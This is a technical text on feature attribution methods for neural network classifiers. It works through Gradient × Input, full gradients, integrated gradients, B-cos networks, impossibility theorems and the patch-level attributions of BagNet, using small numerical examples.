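| A | B | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> > *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 1 | 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2 |
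| on | off | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> > *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1 | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> |
| off | on | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 1 | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 2 |
| off | off | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1 | 0 |

At the point (2, 1), A outputs 3 and B outputs 2, so *f* = 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. With both units on, the gradient is (4, 1) and the constant is −2. The products of gradient and input are 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the constant gives the output, 8 + 1 − 2 = 7.

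These products are the attributions given by Gradient × Input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, credit the method to Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues, who wanted sharper heatmaps than the gradient alone gives. Hesse et al. also note that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network by its own rules, reduces to Gradient × Input in ReLU networks without its corrections for numerical instability.

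### Why the sum does not predict the effect of removal

Gradient × Input attributes 8 of the output at (2, 1) to *x*<sub>1</sub>, but setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 lowers the output by only 7, to 0. As *x*<sub>1</sub> decreases from 2 to 0.5, the output falls from 7 to 1, with a slope of 4. Unit A switches off at 0.5, which reduces the slope to 2, and the output then falls from 1 to 0. The total fall would be 8 if the slope stayed at 4 all the way to *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0. Setting *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 instead lowers the output by 1, which matches its attribution because neither unit switches.

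The function *g* = 4*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 2 has no ReLUs. At (2, 1) it has the same output, gradient and attributions as *f*, but setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 lowers *g* by 8. The attributions describe only the linear piece that contains the input, and functions that share this piece can differ anywhere else. Removing an object from a photograph is likely to flip many ReLUs and so move the input to a different piece.

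The split also depends on which value of each input counts as zero, much as it depends on the baseline in the three-pixel model, and preprocessing can change that value. If preprocessing subtracts 1 from both inputs and the network's biases change to compensate, the function stays the same, but the attributions at the original input (2, 1) change from 8 and 1 to 4 and 0, and the constant rises from −2 to 3. Image classifiers often subtract the average colour from every pixel, so a pixel of exactly that colour gets an attribution of zero.

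### Where the constant comes from

Without biases, the constant disappears. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that *f*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·*x* for every ReLU network without biases. In such a network, multiplying the input by any positive *k* multiplies every unit's value by *k* and switches no ReLU on or off, so *f*(*kx*) = *k f*(*x*). If *k* = 1 + ε for a tiny ε, the output grows by ε*f*(*x*). By the definition of the gradient, it also grows by ε∇*f*(*x*)·*x*, so *f*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·*x*. If unit B had no bias, the output at (2, 1) would be 3 + 2 × 3 = 9, which equals 8 + 1.

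To cover networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The identity then applies to the enlarged network and gives

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b.$$

The second term divides the constant among the units whose biases produce it. In the two-input network, the bias of B is −1 and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 2, so all of the −2 comes from B. The full gradient consists of the input gradient and these per-unit bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks the shifts from batch normalisation were often much larger than the explicit biases, so the constant is too large to ignore.

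The bias terms matter most where the gradient is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so Gradient × Input gives *x* an attribution of 0. The full gradient assigns the whole output to the bias outside the ReLU. The sum is correct, but it doesn't show that *x* had to be large for the output to reach 1.

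In a convolutional layer, each kernel has one bias, which the layer adds at every position. The kernel's bias terms therefore form a grid with the shape of the feature map, which one can display as a heatmap. Srinivas and Fleuret combine all these grids and the Gradient × Input map into a single picture called FullGrad. For each grid, they take absolute values, rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The picture no longer adds up to the score, because these steps discard signs and relative sizes. They also found that taking absolute values helped in a test of finding unimportant pixels in photographs, but hurt in a test of finding the strokes that distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 3.

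### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the straight-line method of Sundararajan and colleagues, leaves no separate constant, because it divides up the difference between the outputs at the input *x* and at a baseline *x*′. In symbols, it is the average gradient along the line times the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

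In a ReLU network, the line crosses a series of linear regions, and the gradient is constant in each. The integral is therefore an average of the regions' slopes, weighted by the share of the line in each region. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), A is on and B is off for the first third, where the slopes are (2, −1). Both are on for the other two thirds, where the slopes are (4, 1). The average slopes are 10/3 and 1/3, so the attributions are 20/3 ≈ 6.67 and 1/3 ≈ 0.33. They add up to the output, 7, because *f*(0, 0) = 0. Compared with Gradient × Input, the method in effect divides the constant of −2 between the inputs, with −1.33 going to *x*<sub>1</sub> and −0.67 to *x*<sub>2</sub>.

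| At (2, 1) | *x*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 6.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Shapley value from (0, 0) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fall in output when this input alone becomes 0 | 7 | 1 | |

The first three rows differ from one another, but each adds up to 7. The last row adds up to 8 because the two removals overlap. Once *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0, removing *x*<sub>2</sub> as well changes nothing. So no list that adds up to 7 could reproduce both numbers in the last row.

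Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 to *x*, even though the function is flat there. Between a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore ½, and *x* receives 2 × ½ = 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have, and claimed that it was the only method satisfying a certain set of them. Other researchers found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) review these counterexamples and prove corrected versions of the claim with additional axioms. They also present a theorem about attribution methods for analytic functions, which are a class of smooth functions. It requires completeness, linearity,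 zero attribution for inputs that never affect the output, and no negative attribution when the function never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Every method that meets these four conditions is an average over paths on which each input moves from its baseline value to its actual one without reversing direction. Integrated gradients uses the single straight path, and the Shapley value averages over paths that change one input at a time. Both meet the conditions, so choosing between them requires other criteria.

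Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also point out that the method can be undefined. For max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the whole line from the baseline to the input lies on the boundary between two regions, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

### Networks without biases

Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per image. Hesse and colleagues wanted attributions fast enough to compute at every training step, for example to penalise a network that relies on the wrong features, so they proposed removing all biases. Scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the straight line from zero to any image stays in one linear region. The average gradient along the line is then the gradient at the image, which means integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals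 Gradient × Input exactly and takes only one backward pass.

Hesse and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with and without biases. The table lists their top-five accuracy and the mean relative difference between Gradient × Input and numerically computed integrated gradients.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
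| Top-5 accuracy without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between attributions with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between attributions without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. That is fair for AlexNet and VGG16, but the ResNet's error rate rose from 7.44% to 8.88%, an increase of about a fifth. The lower half of the table shows that, in networks with biases, two methods gave almost unrelated numbers, although both are exact sums apart from how they treat the constant. Ordinary networks have biases, so this result matters for anyone who interprets their heatmaps.

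Changing the contrast of an input also leaves a bias-free network's ranking of the classes unchanged. Multiplying the input by 0.3, for example, multiplies every logit by 0.3. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast, the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet did not change, while that of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply. However, a zero input always gives a zero output, which may not suit some tasks. The baseline can also no longer be chosen freely, and input values close to zero tend to get small attributions even where they matter.

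### Smooth activations

Vision transformers and ConvNeXt use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input *z* by Φ(*z*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, so its gate varies continuously between 0 and 1. A network with GELUs has no linear regions, and any change to the input, however small, changes the coefficients.

With a smooth activation such as GELU, the output can still be written as an exact sum, and there are two natural ways to do it. Srinivas and Fleuret replace each activation by its tangent, *σ*(*z*) = *σ*′(*z*)*z* + *b<sub>σ</sub>*, and count the remainder *b<sub>σ</sub>* as an implicit bias. For GELU at *z* = 1, the value is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083, so the implicit bias is −0.242. Alternatively, GELU can be written as Φ(*z*)*z*, with the gate Φ(*z*) as the coefficient. The value at *z* = 1 is then 0.841 × 1 with no implicit bias, but the coefficient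 is no longer the gradient. For a ReLU, the gate and the slope are the same number, so both methods give the same sum.

Integrated gradients does not have this ambiguity, because it needs only the gradient along the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that its attributions for networks with ReLU and max functions agree with those for softplus approximations of the same networks. Softplus is a smooth curve that can approximate the ReLU as closely as one likes.

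### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, build a network from units whose coefficients depend on the input by design. An ordinary unit computes *w*·*x*, which equals the length of *w* times the length of *x* times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit fixes the length of *w* at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power *B*, keeping its sign:

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,w)) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\; w \cdot x.$$

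The second form is a linear unit with a gate that is open when the weights point in the same direction as the input and closes as they diverge. For *B* > 1 the unit is non-linear, so the network needs no ReLU. Multiplying the gated weight matrices of all layers gives a single matrix *W*(*x*) with *f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x*. Multiplying its entries by the corresponding input values gives a contribution map that adds up to the score.

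Böhle and colleagues note that an ordinary ReLU network also has an exact linear summary for each image, but that people generally can't interpret it. The B-cos design is meant to make the summary's coefficients readable. A unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only if the weights align with the input. Training to raise the correct class's score therefore pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. When displayed as colours, the coefficients can resemble the object. Böhle and colleagues converted VGG, ResNet, Inception and DenseNet models and report similar accuracy on ImageNet. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the design to transformers.

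The network also receives each pixel as six numbers: the red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of these. With only the three colour values, a black pixel would be all zeros and could never contribute anything, so the maps would favour bright areas.

A single B-cos unit shows that an input's contribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose *B* = 2, the weights are (1, 0) and the input vector is (3, 4). The vector has length 5 and its cosine with the weights is 0.6, so the output is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The gated weights are (0.6, 0), and the contributions are 1.8 and 0. The second input lowers the output despite its contribution of zero, since setting it to 0 aligns the input vector with the weights and raises the output to 3. For the same unit, Gradient × Input gives 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8 and correctly give the second input a negative sign.

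*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the design to networks that process graphs, with small losses in accuracy. It calls the property *f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x* dynamic linearity, and notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way but that their coefficients do not generally measure alignment. This difference matters because dynamic linearity alone is a very weak condition. Any function satisfies it for non-zero inputs with *W*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)*x*<sup>⊤</sup>/‖*x*‖². For the two-input ReLU network at (2, 1), this choice gives contributions of 5.6 and 1.4, which add up to 7 but reveal nothing about the network beyond its output. An exact sum is informative only to the extent that its coefficients come from the network's own computation and have a meaning within it.

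### Completeness against constancy within a region

Within a linear region, the network uses the same coefficients *w* and *b* for every input, so one might want the attributions to stay the same there too. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence. A saliency map, which is a list with one number per input value, satisfies it if the map depends only on *w* and *b*, and not on where in the region the input lies. The plain gradient satisfies weak dependence, but Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness in general.

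Attributions that stay the same within a region can't satisfy completeness in its usual sense, because their total is constant there while the output varies. Srinivas and Fleuret use a much looser definition, which requires only that some formula recover the output from the map and the input together. The gradient of a bias-free network meets this definition, since multiplying it by the input elementwise and summing the products gives the output.

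The proof uses the fact that a linear piece with *D* inputs has *D* + 1 coefficients, namely *D* slopes and one constant. A map that satisfies weak dependence has to compress these into *D* numbers, so two different linear pieces must have the same map. The formula would then return the same output for both pieces at every input in the region, but different linear pieces cannot agree throughout a region. (Strictly, the compression step requires the map to vary continuously with the coefficients. Otherwise, one number could encode two by interleaving their digits, though no actual heatmap does this.) The result does not hold for bias-free networks, because their linear pieces have no constant. Full gradients avoid it in networks with biases because they include a number for every bias.

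Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict by applying integrated gradients to a function that equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub> when both inputs are at most 1, 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (10, 6) at the point (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). All three points lie in the region where the output is 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, yet *x*<sub>1</sub> appears more important than *x*<sub>2</sub> at the first, equally important at the second and less important at the third. The ranking changes because two thirds of the line from the baseline to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where *x*<sub>2</sub> has the steeper slope, compared with only a quarter of the line to (4, 4).

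This function jumps where only one input crosses 1, so no ReLU network can compute it. But the effect also occurs without a jump. In the two-input ReLU network, (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) lie in the same region, where the slope for *x*<sub>2</sub> is +1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives *x*<sub>2</sub> an attribution of +0.33 at (2, 1) and −0.17 at (1, 0.5). The second attribution is negative because of the first part of the line, where B is off and increasing *x*<sub>2</sub> lowers the output.

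Srinivas and Fleuret find such results counter-intuitive, but one can defend them because integrated gradients accounts for the whole change in output from baseline to input, including the early part of the line. The gradient measures the effect of small changes around the current input. Problems arise when someone uses one method to measure what the other measures.

### What attributions cannot show about nearby inputs

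Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalise this problem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees one feature's attribution for one input and wants to know how the model responds when that feature changes somewhat. For example, the user might ask whether a higher credit score would help a loan application, or whether a classifier is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray.

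The theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorems also assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user asks about, as a black image usually does. Finally, they assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

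Under these assumptions, the class contains a model for every combination of behaviour near the input and attribution value. For a function of one variable, completeness requires the attribution at *x* = 1 with baseline 0 to be *f*(1) − *f*(0). This is 3 for the model *f*(*x*) = 3*x*, and also for a model that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 4 at *x* = 0.5 and then falls to 3 at *x* = 1. But increasing *x* slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

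The main theorem states the consequence for a user who must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision rule based only on the attribution,

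$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain clinical trial admission criteria had no effect on measured survival.

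The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study a very simple family of functions, *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, for suitable baselines, between a quarter and half of the time the attribution at *x* = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope. They also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and compared attributions with the effect of varying single features. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient and other local methods were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

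The image result is less serious than it sounds because the features were single pixels, ten sampled from each image, and few people want to know what happens when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. The theorem extends to groups of features, so it applies to image regions, but the experiment doesn't show how often attributions for regions mislead in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe ways to avoid the problem, each of which restricts either the models or the question. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns small enough changes, the gradient answers it reliably, while complete and linear methods can still fail. For larger changes, one can run the model on changed inputs and see how the output changes. They prove that this works for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. In their example, a user asks whether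 a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By their formula, five runs would be enough for a single feature. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical for a few well-chosen questions but not for a complete map of the image.

### Attributions as sums over all regions

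Gradient × Input uses only the linear region that contains the image, and integrated gradients uses the regions along one line. Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive a formula that can include every region. They start with models that output 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 outside, and let the user choose each feature's attribution for such a model. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous function. If the attribution method is linear and gives close functions close attributions, the user's choice therefore determines the attributions for every continuous model.

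The choice amounts to a weighting *μ<sub>j,x</sub>* over the input space for each feature *j* and input *x*. Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that all inputs lie between 0 and 1. For a function with regions *P*, slopes *a<sub>P</sub>* and constants *b<sub>P</sub>*, the attribution is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_P \mu_{j,x}(P)\,\big(a_P \cdot m_P + b_P\big),$$

where *μ<sub>j,x</sub>*(*P*) is the weight of the region and *m<sub>P</sub>* is its centre of mass under the weighting, which can differ for each *j* and *x*. The bracket is the value of the region's linear piece at that centre. The constants *b<sub>P</sub>* enter directly, so no bias is left over.

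One simple weighting keeps feature *j* at its actual value and spreads the weight evenly over all values of the others. Applied to the two-input network at (1, 1), where the output is 3, the attribution of *x*<sub>1</sub> uses the line from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Both units are on along this line and its centre is (1, 0.5), so the attribution is 4 + 0.5 − 2 = 2.5. The attribution of *x*<sub>2</sub> uses the line from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which crosses two regions. A is off in the first half, where the output at the centre (0.25, 1) is 0.5, and on in the second half, where the output at the centre (0.75, 1) is 2. The attribution is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.25.

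These add up to 3.75 rather than 3 because Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately give up completeness. They argue that requiring it together with linearity and zero attribution for irrelevant features is too restrictive. They show that, for smooth functions, any method with these three properties equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the function's curvature limits the size of the remainder. Methods that follow the usual axioms should therefore resemble Gradient × Input, including its tendency to highlight edges.

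This argument is weak for ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend it to them by smoothing the corners less and less, but as the smoothing decreases, the curvature at a corner grows without limit, and so does the bound on the remainder. They also cite measurements by Hesse and colleagues as support, but in these, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients agreed only for networks without biases, and differed by 79% to 98% for networks with them.

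The formula is exact, but nobody can list the regions of an image classifier. For models with many inputs, Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead sample points from the weighting and average the outputs. This method also works for networks that are not piecewise linear.

### Coefficients that depend on the whole image

In the two-input network, *x*<sub>1</sub> = 2 contributes 8 when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1. If *x*<sub>2</sub> rises to 5, unit A switches off, the coefficient of *x*<sub>1</sub> drops from 4 to 2, and the same value of *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes 4. The coefficient of *x*<sub>1</sub> therefore depends on both inputs, even though *x*<sub>1</sub> is the only input that appears in the written term.

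In an image classifier, a pixel's coefficient is a sum over the paths from that pixel to the class score on which every ReLU is on. Each path contributes the product of its weights. In ResNet-50, the ReLUs near the end of these paths have receptive fields that cover the whole image. Changing the grass in the corner of a photo of a bird can therefore switch some of these ReLUs on or off, which changes the coefficient of a pixel on the bird's beak.

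The bias terms of the full gradient have the same property. Each term multiplies a unit's bias by the derivative of the class score with respect to that unit, and this derivative depends on every ReLU between the unit and the score. Srinivas and Fleuret display each term at its unit's position because, they write, it depends only on the inputs under the kernel there, but this is true of the unit's value rather than of the term.

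For every image, the output of a ReLU network can therefore be written exactly as a sum over pixels, and one backward pass computes the coefficients. In a photograph of a bird, adding up the terms for the beak's pixels gives the beak's contribution to the sum. The same beak can have a different contribution against a different background, because the coefficients of the pixels in a patch generally depend on pixels outside it.

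## Why a small receptive field makes patch attributions exact

When each of a network's final units depends on only a small square of pixels, or patch, the score of that patch stays the same whatever surrounds it. The class score is an average of the patch scores, so a distant background no longer changes how much a bird's beak contributes to it.

### The sum over patches

Let *x<sub>p</sub>* be the patch of *q* × *q* pixels on which position *p* of the last feature map depends, and let *F* be the function that the convolutional layers compute from a patch. The layers use the same weights everywhere, so *F* is the same at every position, apart from any padding at the border. With global average pooling and a linear classifier, the logit of class *c* is

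$$S_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_p s_c(x_p), \qquad s_c(x_p) = w_c\cdot F(x_p).$$

This rearrangement also turned ResNet-50's logit into an average of 49 position scores, but here each term depends on only *q* × *q* known pixels.

Suppose someone edits the image in several places, and let *δ<sub>i</sub>* be the *i*-th edit. If the edits are more than *q* pixels apart, no patch contains pixels from two of them, so each edit changes its own set of patch scores and leaves the others alone. The total change in the logit is therefore the sum of the separate changes:

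$$S_c(x) - S_c\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(S_c(x) - S_c(x+\delta_i)\big).$$

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) gives this identity for its network, BagNet, and tests how far ordinary classifiers depart from it.

A row of three pixels with two overlapping patches is enough to check the rule. If each patch score is the product of the patch's two pixels, and we leave out the division by *N*, the output is *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>. At (2, 1, 3) the output is 2 + 3 = 5. Setting *x*<sub>1</sub> to 0 lowers it by 2, setting *x*<sub>3</sub> to 0 lowers it by 3, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 5. These effects add up because no patch contains both pixels. Setting only *x*<sub>2</sub> to 0 lowers the output by 5, but setting both *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>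 to 0 also lowers it by 5, not 7, because these two pixels share a patch.

If the patches don't overlap, any combination of them can be replaced by a baseline *x*′, and the additive formula holds for every combination. Patch *p* contributes (*s<sub>c</sub>*(*x<sub>p</sub>*) − *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*′<sub>*p*</sub>))/*N*. Removing the patch lowers the logit by exactly this amount, whichever other patches are present, so this is also its Shapley value. Integrated gradients, summed over the patch's pixels, gives the same number because the derivatives for those pixels involve only that patch's score. The three methods must therefore agree about separate patches, although they disagreed about the single inputs of the two-input ReLU network.

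### Pooling and classifiers that break the sum

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) also classifies each patch's features before averaging the results. Averaging the features first would give the same output, but only because both steps are linear.

With max pooling, it matters whether the classifier is applied before or after pooling. Suppose an image has two patches and the classifier adds up the features. If the patches have features (3, 0) and (0, 3), each patch scores 3, the pooled vector is (3, 3) and the image score is 6. If both patches have features (3, 0), each still scores 3, but the pooled vector is (3, 0) and the image score is 3. The same patch scores can therefore lead to different image scores, so the image score can't be computed from the patch scores alone. With average pooling, the image score is 3 in both cases.

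A non-linear classifier after average pooling causes a similar problem. Suppose the image score is ReLU(*a* − 2), where *a* is the average of one feature over two patches, and the feature is 4 in both. The score is 2. Removing either patch lowers *a* to 2 and the score to 0, so the two separate falls add up to 4. But removing both patches lowers the score by only 2. Brendel and Bethge mention a real network, by Edouard Oyallon and colleagues, that computes features from areas of 14 × 14 pixels but combines them with a non-linear classifier. Its decisions are therefore not a sum over patches, even though its receptive fields are small.

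Normalisation is easier to overlook. Li, Gavves and colleagues (2013), in *Codemaps*, worked out when a score for an image region splits into scores for its parts. The pooled features of the region have to follow from the pooled features of the parts, and the region's score from the parts' scores. Sum pooling with a linear classifier meets both conditions. But many classifiers of the time also divided the pooled vector by its length. If *h<sub>i</sub>* is the feature vector of part *i*, the score becomes

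$$y = \frac{\sum_i w\cdot h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j h_i\cdot h_j}}.$$

For a given image, this is still an exact sum over parts. But the denominator depends on every pair of parts, so changing one part rescales the contributions of all the others. Removing the division would avoid this rescaling, but it lowered mean average precision from 26.9 to 7.0 in a segmentation test by Li and colleagues.

### From patches to pixels

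Nothing in the derivation requires *F* to be piecewise linear. The three-pixel example used products, and a network with GELUs would do equally well. If the network does consist of convolutions, ReLUs and pooling, each patch score splits further:

$$s_c(x_p) = w_c(x_p)\cdot x_p + b_c(x_p).$$

The coefficients now depend only on the pixels in that patch. A pixel that lies in several patches has one coefficient for each, and its coefficient in the logit is their sum divided by *N*. These patches all lie within *q* − 1 pixels of it in each direction, so for *q* = 33 its coefficient in the logit depends on a 65 × 65 pixel square.

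Within a patch, the pixel terms still do not predict the effect of removing pixels, because the removal may flip ReLUs.

### Four patches and two classes

Suppose an image consists of four non-overlapping patches, and a classifier without constant terms gives them the following scores for classes A and B.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Logit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | 6 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
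| Score for B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share in the difference | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1 (sum) |

The classifier chooses A by a margin of 1. Each patch contributes to that margin its score for A minus its score for B, divided by 4. Patch 2 has a positive score for A, but its score for B is higher, so it counts against A in this decision. A heatmap for class A alone would show the patch as evidence for A.

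Differences are also useful because adding 10 to both scores of patch 3 would make it the brightest spot in the heatmap for A without changing the probabilities, as both logits would rise by 2.5.

Removing patch 1 sets both its scores to 0, which lowers the logit of A to 0.5 and that of B to 0.75. A's margin over B falls by exactly 1.25, to −0.25, so the classifier now chooses B. If the baseline patch that replaces patch 1, such as a grey square, has nonzero scores, the calculation uses the difference between the old and new scores.

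Probabilities do not add up in this way. With only these two classes, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.73. Removing patch 1 lowers it by 0.29 and removing patch 4 lowers it by 0.11, while removing patch 2 raises it by 0.09 and removing patch 3 raises it by 0.05. These changes add up to a fall of about 0.27, but removing all four patches makes the logits equal and lowers the probability to 0.5, a fall of 0.23.

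The effect of a patch on the probability also depends on how certain the classifier already is. If other evidence had put A ahead by 5 instead of 1, the loss of patch 1 would lower the probability only from 0.993 to 0.977. What stays constant is the effect on the ratio of the two probabilities, since the softmax makes

$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} = S_A - S_B,$$

however many other classes there are. Patch 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by *e*<sup>1.25</sup> ≈ 3.5 in either case.

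### BagNet

BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its sixteen 3 × 3 convolutions replaced by 1 × 1 convolutions. BagNet-33, which uses patches of 33 × 33 pixels, keeps only the first 3 × 3 convolution in each of the four groups. It also replaces the initial 7 × 7 convolution and max pooling with a 3 × 3 convolution. The first three groups each halve the resolution, so the receptive field is 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33 pixels wide. BagNet-17 also replaces the 3 × 3 convolution in the last group, which removes the 16 from this sum. BagNet-9 replaces those in the last two groups, which removes both the 8 and the 16.

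The global average pooling and the linear classifier are the same as in ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge trained the networks from scratch with the default settings of a standard ImageNet training script. The right class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of images with BagNet-17 and 87.6% with BagNet-33.

BagNet-17 therefore matches AlexNet, whose receptive field is 195 pixels wide. The ordinary ResNet-50 variant of Hesse and colleagues reached 92.6%. On ImageNet, a 33-pixel receptive field is enough for most of the accuracy, so the conjecture by Araujo and colleagues that high-level recognition needs a large receptive field now looks too strong. A larger receptive field still helps, since BagNet-33 makes about two thirds more errors than the ResNet-50 variant, and BagNet-17 makes more than twice as many. Part of that gap may come from the number of weights instead, since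 a 1 × 1 convolution has a ninth as many as a 3 × 3 convolution with the same number of channels.

BagNet is also slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570. Brendel and Bethge attribute this to the reduced downsampling. Neighbouring patches start 8 pixels apart instead of 32, so BagNet-33 has 24 × 24 = 576 positions in its last feature map, compared with 49 in ResNet-50. The closer spacing also makes its heatmaps finer.

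### Bag-of-features classifiers before deep learning

BagNet is named after bag-of-features models, an older family of image classifiers also known as bag-of-words models. These models describe small regions of an image by hand-designed features and assign each region to the most similar entry in a vocabulary of "visual words". They then count how often each word occurs, regardless of position, and classify the image from the counts. Brendel and Bethge put the best top-five accuracy of such models on ImageNet at about 75%.

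BagNet's scores behave somewhat like counts, even though it has no vocabulary. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score of BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise, so that a class's score was the share of patches above the threshold. For some thresholds, top-five accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original. The decision therefore seems to depend more on how many patches favour a class than on how strongly each one does.

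If the classifier is linear and works on raw counts, every occurrence of a word adds that word's weight to the score, whatever else the image contains. Researchers first used this property to save time. Li and colleagues scored 1,000 regions of an image in 23 seconds by using stored scores of small parts, whereas scoring each region separately took 22 minutes.

Others used similar decompositions to explain decisions. Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha (2011), in *The Visual Extent of an Object*, described every 8 × 8 patch of an image by one of 4,096 visual words. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which compares a new image with stored training images. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the frequency of word *i* in the new image and *z<sub>ij</sub>* its frequency in stored image *j*, which has weight *α<sub>j</sub>* and label *t<sub>j</sub>* = ±1. The score is a constant plus a contribution from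 each word,

$$w_i = \sum_j \alpha_j t_j \min(x_i, z_{ij}).$$

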